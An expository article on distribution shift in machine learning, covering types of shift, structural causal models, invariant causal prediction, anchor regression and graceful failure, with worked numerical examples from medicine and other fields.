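# Causal methods and graceful failure in machine learning under distribution shift

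## Distribution shift and causal models

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A model that reads scans from one hospital may lose accuracy at another whose patients, scanners or record-keeping differ, and its output often shows no sign of the loss. Researchers have pursued two remedies. Causal methods aim to base predictions on relationships that stay the same across settings. Methods for graceful failure aim to limit the damage when predictions go wrong.

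### Ordinary training and its assumption

A supervised model takes inputs $X$, such as a patient's vital signs, and predicts a target $Y$, such as whether the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Ordinary training picks the function with the smallest average error on $n$ labelled examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong each prediction is. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The error on past patients matters only as an estimate of the expected error on new ones, $R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$, where $P$ is the distribution that produced the data. With enough examples the estimate is good, provided that every case, old or new, is an independent draw from the same $P$. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point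 out that the classical guarantees of learning theory depend on this condition. If new cases come from another distribution $Q$, the relevant quantity is $R_Q(f)$, and a small $R_P(f)$ puts no general limit on it.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* illustrates the effect of distribution shift with a scenario of 100 patients entering intensive care, 11 of whom develop sepsis. A model trained with ERM on records from 2008–2010 misses one more sepsis case among patients from 2017–2019 than among patients from its own period, and it raises seven more false alarms among the 89 patients without sepsis. This is a moderate loss that could not have been detected from the training error.

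Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) observe in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that there is no point in learning from the training data if nothing connects $Q$ to $P$. Every method for coping with shift therefore has to assume that something stays the same.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$. Researchers usually classify a distribution shift by which of these four factors changes.

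*Covariate shift* is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model built on younger patients and later used on an older population. In *label shift*, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both. *Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the same input should now get a different prediction. It would occur between two medical centres that grade identical scans on slightly different scales. $P(X\mid Y)$ can also change, for example when a new scanner makes the same disease look different.

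These kinds of shift overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose that a symptom appears in 80% of people with a disease and in 20% of people without it. If the prevalence of the disease falls from 10% to 2%, the share of people with the symptom who have the disease falls from 31% to under 8%. A change in prevalence alone has therefore changed $P(Y\mid X)$, the quantity a diagnostic model estimates. Unlike in concept shift proper, anyone who knows the new prevalence can calculate the correction by Bayes' rule.

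Concept shift, a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, is harder to correct. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), engineers can often partly correct changes in $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ or $P(X\mid Y)$ because some component of the process remains stable, whereas concept shift removes the relation that the model learned. Castro and colleagues are more pessimistic about $P(X\mid Y)$. They think standardising the images can help when the scanner has changed, but if the disease itself now appears differently in the body, they see no way to correct for this without strong assumptions about how its appearance has changed. Both are changes in $P(X\mid Y)$, but whether they can be corrected depends on the physical process that caused them.

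### Structural causal models

The classification treats all inputs as one block. It leaves open whether an input causes the target, results from it, or merely shares a cause with it. A structural causal model fills that gap with one equation per variable,

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the variable's direct causes, its *causal parents*, and $U_i$ for noise that is independent of the noise in the other equations. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment. The right-hand side produces the left, and rearranging the equation would turn it into a false statement about the world. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph.

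Butler and colleagues use this one:

**smoking → lung cancer → weight loss ← screening policy**

Lung cancer is the target and smoking is its causal parent. Weight loss is an *anticausal feature*, an effect of the target that helps to predict it. Screening policy indicates which setting the data came from. If a health service extends screening beyond people aged 55 to 74 who have smoked, doctors find more cancers early, before the patients have lost much weight, and the link between cancer and weight loss weakens. The graph is a simplification, because wider screening would presumably also change who gets a diagnosis. If the target is the recorded diagnosis, the graph needs a second arrow from screening policy, pointing to the target.

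An *intervention* changes one or more of the equations and leaves the others as they were. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which set a variable to a constant and so cut the arrows into it, from soft ones, which change a variable's function or its noise. Putting a patient on a strict diet until they reach a fixed weight loss is a hard intervention on weight loss. The diet does not give the patient cancer, because weight loss does not appear in the equation for cancer, but a model fitted to hospital records would raise the patient's predicted risk. We write $P(\text{cancer} \mid do(\text{weight loss}))$ for patients whose weight someone has changed, and $P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{weight loss})$ for patients who arrive with the weight loss. The new screening policy is a soft intervention. Interventions need not be intentional, so the term also covers a new scanner or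 an epidemic.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) introduced the distinction between predicting effects from causes and predicting causes from effects, and argued that the direction affects which learning tasks are easy. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) dates the start of the work to 2009 or 2010, when its author and collaborators suspected that classifiers built on causal mechanisms would withstand covariate shift. The distinction arose when they noticed that many classifiers instead inferred a cause from its effects, which posed a difficulty for this idea.

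The causal direction is not always obvious from the data, because the same pictures can be used in both a causal and an anticausal task. For images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether editing the picture beforehand would have changed the label. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit might well change a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" based on the photograph, so predicting the verdict is causal.

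### The assumption behind the causal programme

If the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution splits into one factor per mechanism:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \mid \mathrm{PA}_i).$$

Any shift must alter at least one factor, and the causal programme rests on the assumption that it usually alters only a few. Schölkopf and colleagues call this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis and illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitudes are distributed differently in the two countries, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature also differs. The physics by which altitude lowers temperature is the same, so $P(\text{temperature}\mid\text{altitude})$ should carry over almost unchanged. The reverse conditional, $P(\text{altitude}\mid\text{temperature})$, does not carry over because it depends on both the physics and the local terrain.

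In the cancer graph, with $S$ for smoking, $C$ for cancer and $W$ for weight loss, the factors are $P(S)$, $P(C\mid S)$ and $P(W\mid C)$. A model that uses both inputs estimates

$$P(C\mid S,W) \propto P(C\mid S)\,P(W\mid C),$$

and a new screening policy spoils it through the second term. A model that uses smoking alone estimates $P(C\mid S)$, which the policy does not touch as long as the graph is right; this is the root of the guarantee that predictors built on causal parents can offer. It costs accuracy in the meantime, because weight loss carries information about cancer that smoking does not.

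How often real shifts are sparse is an empirical question, and Schölkopf and colleagues limit their hypothesis to small changes and to what "usually" happens. The hypothesis seems harder to apply in medicine, where Butler and colleagues consider shifts in several components at once more common than not. They also warn that causal graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. The arrows in a graph can change too. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a new tax that starts to affect demand for a product, when demand had depended only on price.

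### One change in the data, several possible causes

Butler and colleagues open with an invented case to show why the causal description is useful. A sepsis model performs well at the hospital that developed it but badly at a second hospital, where the input data have a different distribution. Investigators try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, which weights each training patient by $p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, or how much more common such patients are at the new hospital than at the original one. This barely helps. They then discover that the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which would give different readings for the same patient, so the right correction is to calibrate the measurements.

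The weighting had to fail because it could not correct the readings. Suppose the second hospital's monitors read heart rate ten beats per minute too high. A patient whose heart beats 95 times a minute shows up as 105, and the model returns the risk it learned for 105. Importance weighting gives more weight to the training patients at 105, but all of them really had a heart rate of 105, so the estimated risk at that reading does not change. Subtracting ten from every reading solves the problem. Now suppose instead that the two hospitals' monitors agree, that patients at the second hospital really do have heart rates ten beats higher, and that a given heart rate carries the same risk at both hospitals. The histogram of readings would look the same as in the first case, but subtracting ten would make the model underestimate the risk, and weighting would be reasonable to try.

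Castro and colleagues match the origins of shift in medical imaging to repairs in much this way. Carried over to the sepsis model, with one row for a change in the definition of sepsis that Butler and colleagues describe, their scheme looks like this:

| What differs at the second hospital | What has changed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are older, but the same readings mean the same risk | Who the patients are | Often none; weighting if the model is too simple to fit both groups |
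| Sepsis is more common | Prevalence | Adjust predictions to the new rate |
| Monitors read differently | How the body's state becomes data | Calibrate the readings |
| Doctors define sepsis by organ dysfunction instead of inflammation | How cases get their labels | Relabel the data |

A hidden common cause, or confounder, can make a shift harder to interpret. In an example from Barboza and colleagues, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed association between treatment and recovery also changes, even though the treatment works as well as before. If severity was not recorded, observational data alone cannot show whether the treatment's effect or the share of severe cases has changed.

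A change of equipment does not always cause a data shift. In hospital records that *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* examined, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and no data shift followed. A causal graph can show where a shift might occur, but someone still has to check the data to see whether it did.

### Domain generalisation and domain adaptation

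The options for handling a shift also depend on what developers know about the new setting. A *domain*, or environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one year or one camera. In *domain adaptation*, developers have some data from the new domain, typically inputs without labels, while in *domain generalisation* they have none. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, describe domain generalisation as using one or several different but related domains to learn a model that works on an unseen one. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) also distinguishes the two by whether target samples are available during training.

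For the sepsis model, adaptation would mean that the second hospital shares its patients' vital signs before launch. The developers could then compute importance weights, which require $p_{\text{new}}(x)$. Under domain generalisation, they would have to prepare for the second hospital without seeing any of its records, perhaps by comparing several other hospitals. Adaptation is the easier problem, though privacy rules and the cost of retraining can make it infeasible. Unlabelled data also reveal only $P(X)$, so the developers could not have used them to distinguish faulty monitors from patients whose hearts were really beating faster.

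### Graceful failure

No assumption about what stays stable will hold everywhere, so a model also needs an acceptable way to fail. The bad outcome is *silent failure*, a confident wrong output with no warning. Failure is graceful when at least one of three conditions holds: the error stays within a known bound, such as below a stated rate for every shift in a specified family; the system signals that its prediction may be unreliable; or the system falls back on a safe default, such as a simpler rule or a human decision.

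*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) stresses that an out-of-distribution score, which rises as an input looks less like the training data, can flag a suspect prediction without providing a replacement. For language models, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes the fallback. A model that cannot reliably solve a task should undo its changes, tell the user it is stuck, or pass the task to another model. The paper ranks success above fallback and fallback above error.

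In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used commercial sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% in the third week before a hospital's first case to 21% in the third week after it. At the University of Michigan, staff had to supply both the warning signal and the default response. Nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

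An early research proposal by Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, combined the two remedies. He wrote it for a grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy dates the programme's call for proposals to the first half of 2015. The institute's grant page, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, lists a recommended award of $255,160. Liang wrote that failures under changed conditions are "often silent and difficult to diagnose" and planned three lines of work: models that perform reliably on any distribution within a "safe" family, algorithms that infer the process underlying the data, and tests during operation that detect broken assumptions and "trigger a reasonable fallback".

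The middle line is closest to causal methods, though Liang's abstract never uses the word "causal". It refers to the "underlying process" and the "underlying reason" for a prediction, and the planned tools were algorithms for models with hidden variables. The work is thus linked to structural causal models more by purpose than by technique. Liang was more concrete about failure. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reports the example of a user who asks a system how many painkillers to take, where "I don't know" is a better reply than a dangerous guess.

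## Predicting from causes alone

The reason a cancer model based on smoking alone still works under a new screening policy applies to any target $Y$ with causal parents $\mathrm{PA}_Y$. Interventions on variables other than $Y$ may give the parents unusual values, but they don't change how $Y$ depends on the parents, so $P(Y\mid \mathrm{PA}_Y)$ is the same in every domain. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces this observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who published it in 1943.

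A stable conditional distribution guarantees a stable error only if the noise is additive, $Y = g(\mathrm{PA}_Y) + U$, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. The error of the predictor $g(\mathrm{PA}_Y)$ is then exactly $U$, and its mean squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(U)$ whatever happens to the other variables. If the noise scales with a parent, as in $Y = X_1 + X_1U$, doubling the spread of $X_1$ quadruples the mean squared error. Even then, no other function of the parents would predict better, and interventions on the effects of $Y$ do not change the error, because they cannot affect the parents.

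### One cause and one effect

Let $X_1$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y := X_1 + U, \qquad X_2 := bY + V,$$

where $U$ and $V$ are independent noise terms, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph has the same shape as the one for cancer: $X_1$ is the causal parent, like smoking, and $X_2$ is an anticausal feature, like weight loss. In training $b = 1$. In a new domain $b$ may differ.

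Ordinary least squares picks the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that minimise the average squared error of $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. At the minimum the error is uncorrelated with both features. In training $X_2$ has variance 3, its covariance with $X_1$ is 1 and its covariance with $Y$ is 2, so the two conditions are

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + 3w_2 = 2.$$

Both weights come out at 0.5. To see how this predictor fares at other values of $b$, substitute the equations for $Y$ and $X_2$ into its error:

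$$Y - \tfrac12 X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2 = \tfrac{1-b}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{2-b}{2}U - \tfrac12 V.$$

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add up to a mean squared error of

$$\frac{(1-b)^2 + (2-b)^2 + 1}{4} = \frac{b^2 - 3b + 3}{2}.$$

In training, least squares has an error of 0.5. The causal predictor, $X_1$, misses by $U$ and has an error of 1. At $b=-1$, the least squares error rises to 3.5, while the causal predictor's error is still 1.

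The two predictors have equal error when $b^2 - 3b + 1 = 0$, which gives $b = (3 \pm \sqrt5)/2$, or about 0.38 and 2.62. Between those values, least squares has the lower error. At $b = 1.5$ its error is 0.375, lower than in training, because a larger $b$ makes $X_2$ a more precise measurement of $Y$. The link between $Y$ and $X_2$ can therefore lose more than half its strength, or more than double, before the causal predictor does better.

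Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, make the same point with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose that 95% of the animals stand on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) in one set of pictures and 70% in another. A method that uses only stable relations drops the background, because its relation to the animal varies. This is the right choice for a new set in which the background misleads more often than it helps, but it may discard useful information in any set where more than half of the animals stand on their usual background.

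The comparison also depends on whether the goal is low error in the worst domain or low average error across domains. If $b$ varies from domain to domain around a mean of 1 with variance $s^2$, the average error of least squares is $(1+s^2)/2$, and the causal predictor has lower average error only if $s$ exceeds 1. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) proves a general result for this graph with any number of causes. When the coefficient corresponding to $b$ averages zero across domains, least squares on the pooled training data never beats the causal predictor on average. When its average is not zero, the causal predictor is guaranteed to do better on average only if the coefficient varies enough.

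### The worst-case guarantee

In the worst case the causal predictor has a firmer claim. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of domains that might occur, and look for the predictor $h$ whose largest error over all of them is smallest:

$$\min_h \max_{e\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-h(X))^2\big].$$

For linear models, according to Bühlmann, the minimax predictor is the one that uses the causal coefficients. This result assumes that the data include every parent of $Y$, that no intervention changes $Y$'s equation, and that interventions on the other variables may be arbitrarily large.

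In the example, the error of $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ contains the term $(1-w_2b)^2$. For any nonzero $w_2$, however small, this term grows without limit as $b$ does, so the worst-case error is infinite. With $w_2 = 0$, the best choice is $w_1 = 1$.

Very large interventions are sufficient for the result but not necessary. When $b=0$, $X_2$ is pure noise, and no predictor of any form can have an error below 1. The causal predictor's error is always 1, so no predictor can have a lower worst-case error if $b=0$ is possible. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves this more generally: the causal function is a minimax solution if $\mathcal F$ includes at least one intervention that makes the features independent of the unobserved influences on $Y$. But if $b$ is certain to stay between 0.5 and 1.5, least squares is the better choice, with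 a worst-case error of 0.875. Anchor regression makes use of such limits by guarding against shifts only up to a chosen size.

If the assumption about $Y$'s own equation fails, the feature that a causal predictor leaves out can help. Suppose that $b$ stays at 1 but $Y$ is now one unit higher for any given $X_1$, as might happen if a hospital adopted a laxer definition of a disease. The causal predictor's error doubles to 2, because its predictions depend only on $X_1$ and do not adjust to this concept shift. The error of least squares rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because $X_2$ goes up along with $Y$ and so partly reflects the change.

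Prediction from causes also suffers when a parent is unobserved. Suppose a hidden variable $H$ contributes half the variance of $X_1$ and also affects $Y$ directly, so that $Y := X_1 + H + U$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ now gives a slope of 1.5, because $X_1$ carries information about $H$, and the error is 1.25. If someone then sets $X_1$ at random, with the same mean and variance, $X_1$ is no longer correlated with $H$ and the error rises to 1.75. A predictor with the true causal slope of 1 would have an error of 1.5 in both situations. It is still the minimax choice if such an intervention is possible, but an ordinary regression on the observed parent does not find it.

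In practice, the guarantee is also limited because it concerns the true function $g$, and developers have only an estimate from data. Christiansen and colleagues show that when interventions push the features outside the range seen in training, good prediction requires strong assumptions about the function's shape, such as that it continues in a straight line. In simulations by Kühne and colleagues with a nonlinear model, an opponent who chose the interventions could somewhat raise the error of a parent-based predictor by moving the inputs to where the fitted curve was inaccurate. More training data reduced this problem but did not fix a predictor that used all the features.

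### Effects that are safe to use

Such opponents are plausible. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer that prices car policies by the number of safety features and the colour of the car, both of which correlate with claims. A customer who sees the prices can add safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose another colour, which changes only the price. A predictor that uses only the causes of claims ignores colour, so customers cannot lower their price by changing it.

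Predicting from causes alone may still be more cautious than necessary. Suppose the example had a third feature, $X_3 := Y + W$, where $W$ has variance 1 and no intervention ever changes this equation. The average of $X_1$ and $X_3$ would then have an error of 0.5 at every value of $b$, half that of $X_1$ alone. Kühne and colleagues study a set of features called the stable blanket. It contains the parents of $Y$, the direct effects of $Y$ that interventions can neither change nor reach through another direct effect, and the other causes of those effects. They prove that a predictor built on this set does at least as well as one built on the parents under every permitted intervention. However, it is hard to know in advance which effects interventions will leave untouched.

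Even the stable blanket does not always give the lowest worst-case error. In one of their counterexamples, $Y$ is a fair coin flip with no causes. A reading of the coin is always correct when a switch is off, but wrong with probability $p$ when it is on. Interventions can set the switch in any way, even in response to the coin, but cannot change how the reading depends on the coin and the switch. The stable blanket is empty, so it yields a constant prediction of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. With $p = 0.1$, predicting 0.9 when the reading is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0 gives an expected squared error of at most 0.09 in every domain. An unstable feature can therefore still be worth using if interventions can only slightly weaken its link to the target.

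### Invariant causal prediction

So far we have assumed that the parents of $Y$ are known. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) proposes a way to find them that reverses Haavelmo's observation. If causes have a stable relation to the target, then stability can be evidence of causation. The method, invariant causal prediction, requires labelled data from at least two domains. It can be used without knowing which variables the interventions targeted, provided that they did not target $Y$.

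1. Take every subset $S$ of the features, including the empty one, and test the hypothesis that a single equation $Y = \mu + X_S\gamma + \varepsilon$ holds in all domains, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of noise. In the faster of two versions, this means fitting one regression to the pooled data and checking whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each domain.
2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
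3. Return the features that appear in all of them, that is, the intersection.

Suppose the method has unlimited data from three domains in the running example. In domain A $b=1$, in domain B $b=-1$, and in domain C $b$ is 1 again but $X_1$ has variance 4.

| Features in the regression | Domain A | Domain B | Domain C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 2 | error 5 |
| $X_1$ | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 |
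| $X_2$ | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight −0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.83, error 0.83 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and −0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 |

With all three domains, only $X_1$ passes, so the method returns the right answer. A and C are enough, because $X_1$ and the pair both pass and their intersection is $X_1$. A and B are not enough, because changing $b$ does not affect the distribution of $Y$. The empty set therefore passes along with $X_1$, and the intersection is empty. In general, intervening on an effect of $Y$ can only rule that effect out, while intervening on a cause shows that $Y$ responds to it.

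The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the method returns no feature that is not a parent:

$$P(\hat S \subseteq \mathrm{PA}_Y) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof is short. The set of true parents satisfies the hypothesis, so the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. If the test does not reject it, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only true parents. Only this one test has to be correct, so the method needs no correction for the number of subsets. In simulations by Peters and colleagues across 100 settings, the method kept its rate of false selections at or below 5%, while the rates of rival methods reached 40% and more.

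The method can satisfy the guarantee without finding all the parents, or even any. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes the favourable case, in which the domains meet two conditions. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain every parent of $Y$ and none of its descendants, so the parents form the smallest invariant set. Domains A and B do not meet those conditions, since the empty set is invariant across them but lacks the parent $X_1$.

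### The cost of the search

With $p$ features there are $2^p$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. The search is fast mainly when the answer is empty, because it can stop once that result is certain, which happens when the empty set passes or when the passing sets found so far have no feature in common.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the obstacle. Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of features has a stable, non-zero linear relation to the target, even with only two domains and all variances and covariances known exactly. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every input. Special structure in the data can make the problem easier, and their estimator relies on it. Invariant risk minimisation replaces the search over subsets with a training objective for neural networks.

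In practice, researchers first shorten the list of candidate causes. Peters and colleagues applied their method to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. They used 160 samples of ordinary yeast as one domain and drew the other from 1,479 strains, each missing a single gene. For each target gene, they chose ten candidate causes with a preliminary regression, then tested only the 176 subsets containing up to three of them. However, any cause that the regression misses becomes a hidden cause in the second step.

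### Why the answer is often empty

The yeast search returned eight pairs of genes that the researchers could check against a deletion experiment they had held back. Six were correct, meaning that deleting the first gene pushed the second gene's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. Random guessing would have been right 9% of the time, and the other methods got one or two right among their top eight. But eight pairs is very few for 6,170 genes. When Peters and colleagues relaxed how well a model had to fit, they got 21 pairs, nine of them correct.

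An empty answer can mean either that no subset passes or, as often happens, that too many do. If the domains are identical, the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. If two features are near-copies of each other, each may pass without the other, so the intersection contains neither. Peters and colleagues split data on 4,739 American pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college. Of 8,192 subsets of features, 1,565 passed as predictors of who would earn a bachelor's degree. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect in all 1,565.

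The other possibility is that no subset passes. Given enough data, this happens when the domains differ in $Y$'s own equation, and typically also when the true relation is strongly curved but the test assumes a straight line. By convention, the method again returns the empty set. Bühlmann regards this as conservative, which it is for someone who wants to avoid false causal claims.

This answer is poor for prediction, because a predictor with no features can only return the average of $Y$, which has an error of 2 in the running example. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore choose, among the subsets that pass, the one that predicts best on held-out data from the training domains, instead of intersecting them. Given domains A and B, their rule picks $X_1$, while invariant causal prediction returns no features. Given A and C, however, their rule picks both features, because those domains give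 no evidence that $b$ can change. Its error in a domain like B is then 3.5, whereas invariant causal prediction would have returned $X_1$ and had an error of 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that no test on the training domains can show that a relation will also hold in the next domain.

### Hidden causes

A hidden variable that affects only $Y$ is harmless because it just adds to the noise, but one that affects both $Y$ and a parent can make the method return the wrong variable. Suppose hospitals give different doses of a drug, the dose affects its concentration in the blood, and the concentration affects recovery. Kidney function, which nobody recorded, affects both the concentration and recovery. Concentration is the only recorded parent, but it fails the test. Patients who reach a given concentration on a high dose tend to have kidneys that clear the drug quickly, so they recover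 better than patients with the same concentration on a low dose. Dose passes the test, both alone and together with concentration, so the method takes the intersection of these two sets and returns dose instead of concentration.

Under a technical condition that excludes exact cancellations between causal paths, Peters and colleagues prove that even when the method makes this error, it returns only ancestors of $Y$, meaning direct or indirect causes, with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The dose is a cause of recovery, but it is a weaker basis for prediction than a parent. If a new hospital uses a tablet that the body absorbs differently, the same dose leads to a different concentration, and the relation between dose and recovery changes even though $Y$'s equation has not.

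Kühne and colleagues ran a physical experiment that probably involved a hidden cause. They used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with an adjustable-colour lamp and with infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no value derived from the first infrared sensor. An automated opponent was given the predictor and then chose among up to 49 settings that altered the sensors at the third position, aiming to lower the average prediction. The predictor that used every feature did worst when the opponent had many settings to choose from.

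The available information about the device suggested a graph in which the lamp's colour was the only safe feature, but readings from different sensors were more closely related than that graph allowed. The researchers suspect that something like background light reached all the sensors. A search for feature subsets that were both stable and predictive, using three training domains and no graph, selected the colour and the two sensors at the second position. No other predictor in the comparison had a lower error than the one using this subset, except when the opponent had very few settings to choose from.

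## Protection against shifts of limited size

Predicting from causes alone protects against interventions of any size, but it loses accuracy when the shifts are small. Least squares on every feature does better under small shifts but can fail under large ones. Several methods compromise between the two, and most have a parameter, $\gamma$, that sets how large a shift the predictor should withstand.

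### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, use an observed source of shift $A$, which they call the anchor. It might record the hospital, the year or the experimental batch. Developers need it only for the training data, and nothing else in the system may influence it. Let $r = Y - X^\top b$ be the residual of a linear predictor, and let $P_A r$ be the part of it that $A$ explains. If $A$ records the hospital, that part is the average residual at each hospital. Anchor regression picks the coefficients $b$ that minimise

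$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ penalises predictions more heavily for being too high on average in one domain and too low in another. To compute the estimate, an analyst centres the data, multiplies the domain averages of $X$ and $Y$ by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaves the deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs least squares on the transformed data.

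The guarantee assumes a linear structural causal model in which $A$ enters through a term $MA$, where the matrix $M$ says how strongly $A$ pushes each variable. In a new domain some other shift $v$ takes the place of $MA$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective above equals the largest mean squared error over all shifts with

$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]M^\top,$$

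where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In words, $v$ must point in a direction in which $A$ moved the training data, and its square may be up to $\gamma$ times the average square seen there.

As an example, let $Y$ be some bodily quantity with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $X$ be a monitor's reading of it:

$$X := Y + A + V,$$

where $V$ is noise of variance 1. The training data come equally from two hospitals. At one the monitors read one unit too high ($A = 1$), and at the other one unit too low ($A = -1$). At a new hospital with an offset of $v$, the predictor $bX$ has an error of

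$$(1-b)^2 + b^2 + b^2v^2.$$

This grows with $v^2$, so among offsets with $v^2 \le \gamma$ it is largest when $v^2 = \gamma$. Minimising this worst case gives $b = 1/(2+\gamma)$, which is one third for least squares ($\gamma = 1$) and 0.1 for $\gamma = 8$.

| Squared offset at the new hospital | Least squares ($\gamma = 1$) | Anchor regression ($\gamma = 8$) | Constant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
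| 1 (as in training) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.44 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 100 | 11.67 | 1.82 | 1 |

A predictor that uses only causes of $Y$ would return the constant prediction, because the only feature is an effect of $Y$. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 8$ is designed to fail gracefully. Its error cannot exceed 0.90 while the squared offset is at most 8, but at the two original hospitals its error is 25% higher than that of least squares. Beyond the limit the guarantee no longer holds, but the error rises only about an eleventh as fast as that of least squares. It stays below the error of the constant prediction until the squared offset reaches 18, compared with 4 for least squares. Neither predictor indicates when the offset has become too large.

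Analysts cannot tell from the training data how large the next shift will be, so they have to choose $\gamma$ themselves. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that if all the variables are jointly normal, setting $\gamma = 3.84$ minimises the 95th percentile of the mean squared error across values of $A$. This value is useful if the new domain resembles a fresh draw from the same population of domains, but much less useful if it is unlike any of them.

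Anchor regression allows for hidden common causes, which can make invariant causal prediction give wrong results. In another example from the paper, a hidden $H$ affects both variables, with $X := A + H + \text{noise}$ and $Y := X + 2H + \text{noise}$. The causal coefficient is 1, but least squares estimates it as 1.67. If a new domain fixes $A$ at 1.8, the equations imply an error of 5.00 for the causal coefficient, 4.66 for least squares and 4.29 for anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$. The anchor may also act on $H$ or $Y$. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues let the shift act on $H$, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares at every size of shift they plotted.

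Anchor regression relies on the coefficients staying fixed across domains. In the earlier example with one cause and one effect, the coefficient $b$ that linked $Y$ to its effect changed from 1 to −1 between two domains. An anchor that recorded the domain would not help there, because every variable averages zero in both domains and so does every residual. The method would return the least squares answer for any $\gamma$.

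### Robustness over a distance ball

Distributionally robust optimisation also minimises a worst case, but its usual form needs neither an anchor nor a causal model. Developers choose a measure of distance $D$ between distributions and a radius $\rho$, then look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error over every distribution $Q$ with $D(Q,P) \le \rho$, where $P$ is the training distribution. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* that this constraint limits the size of a shift without modelling how it arises. A radius large enough to include the relevant shifts may also include many that the process behind the data could never produce.

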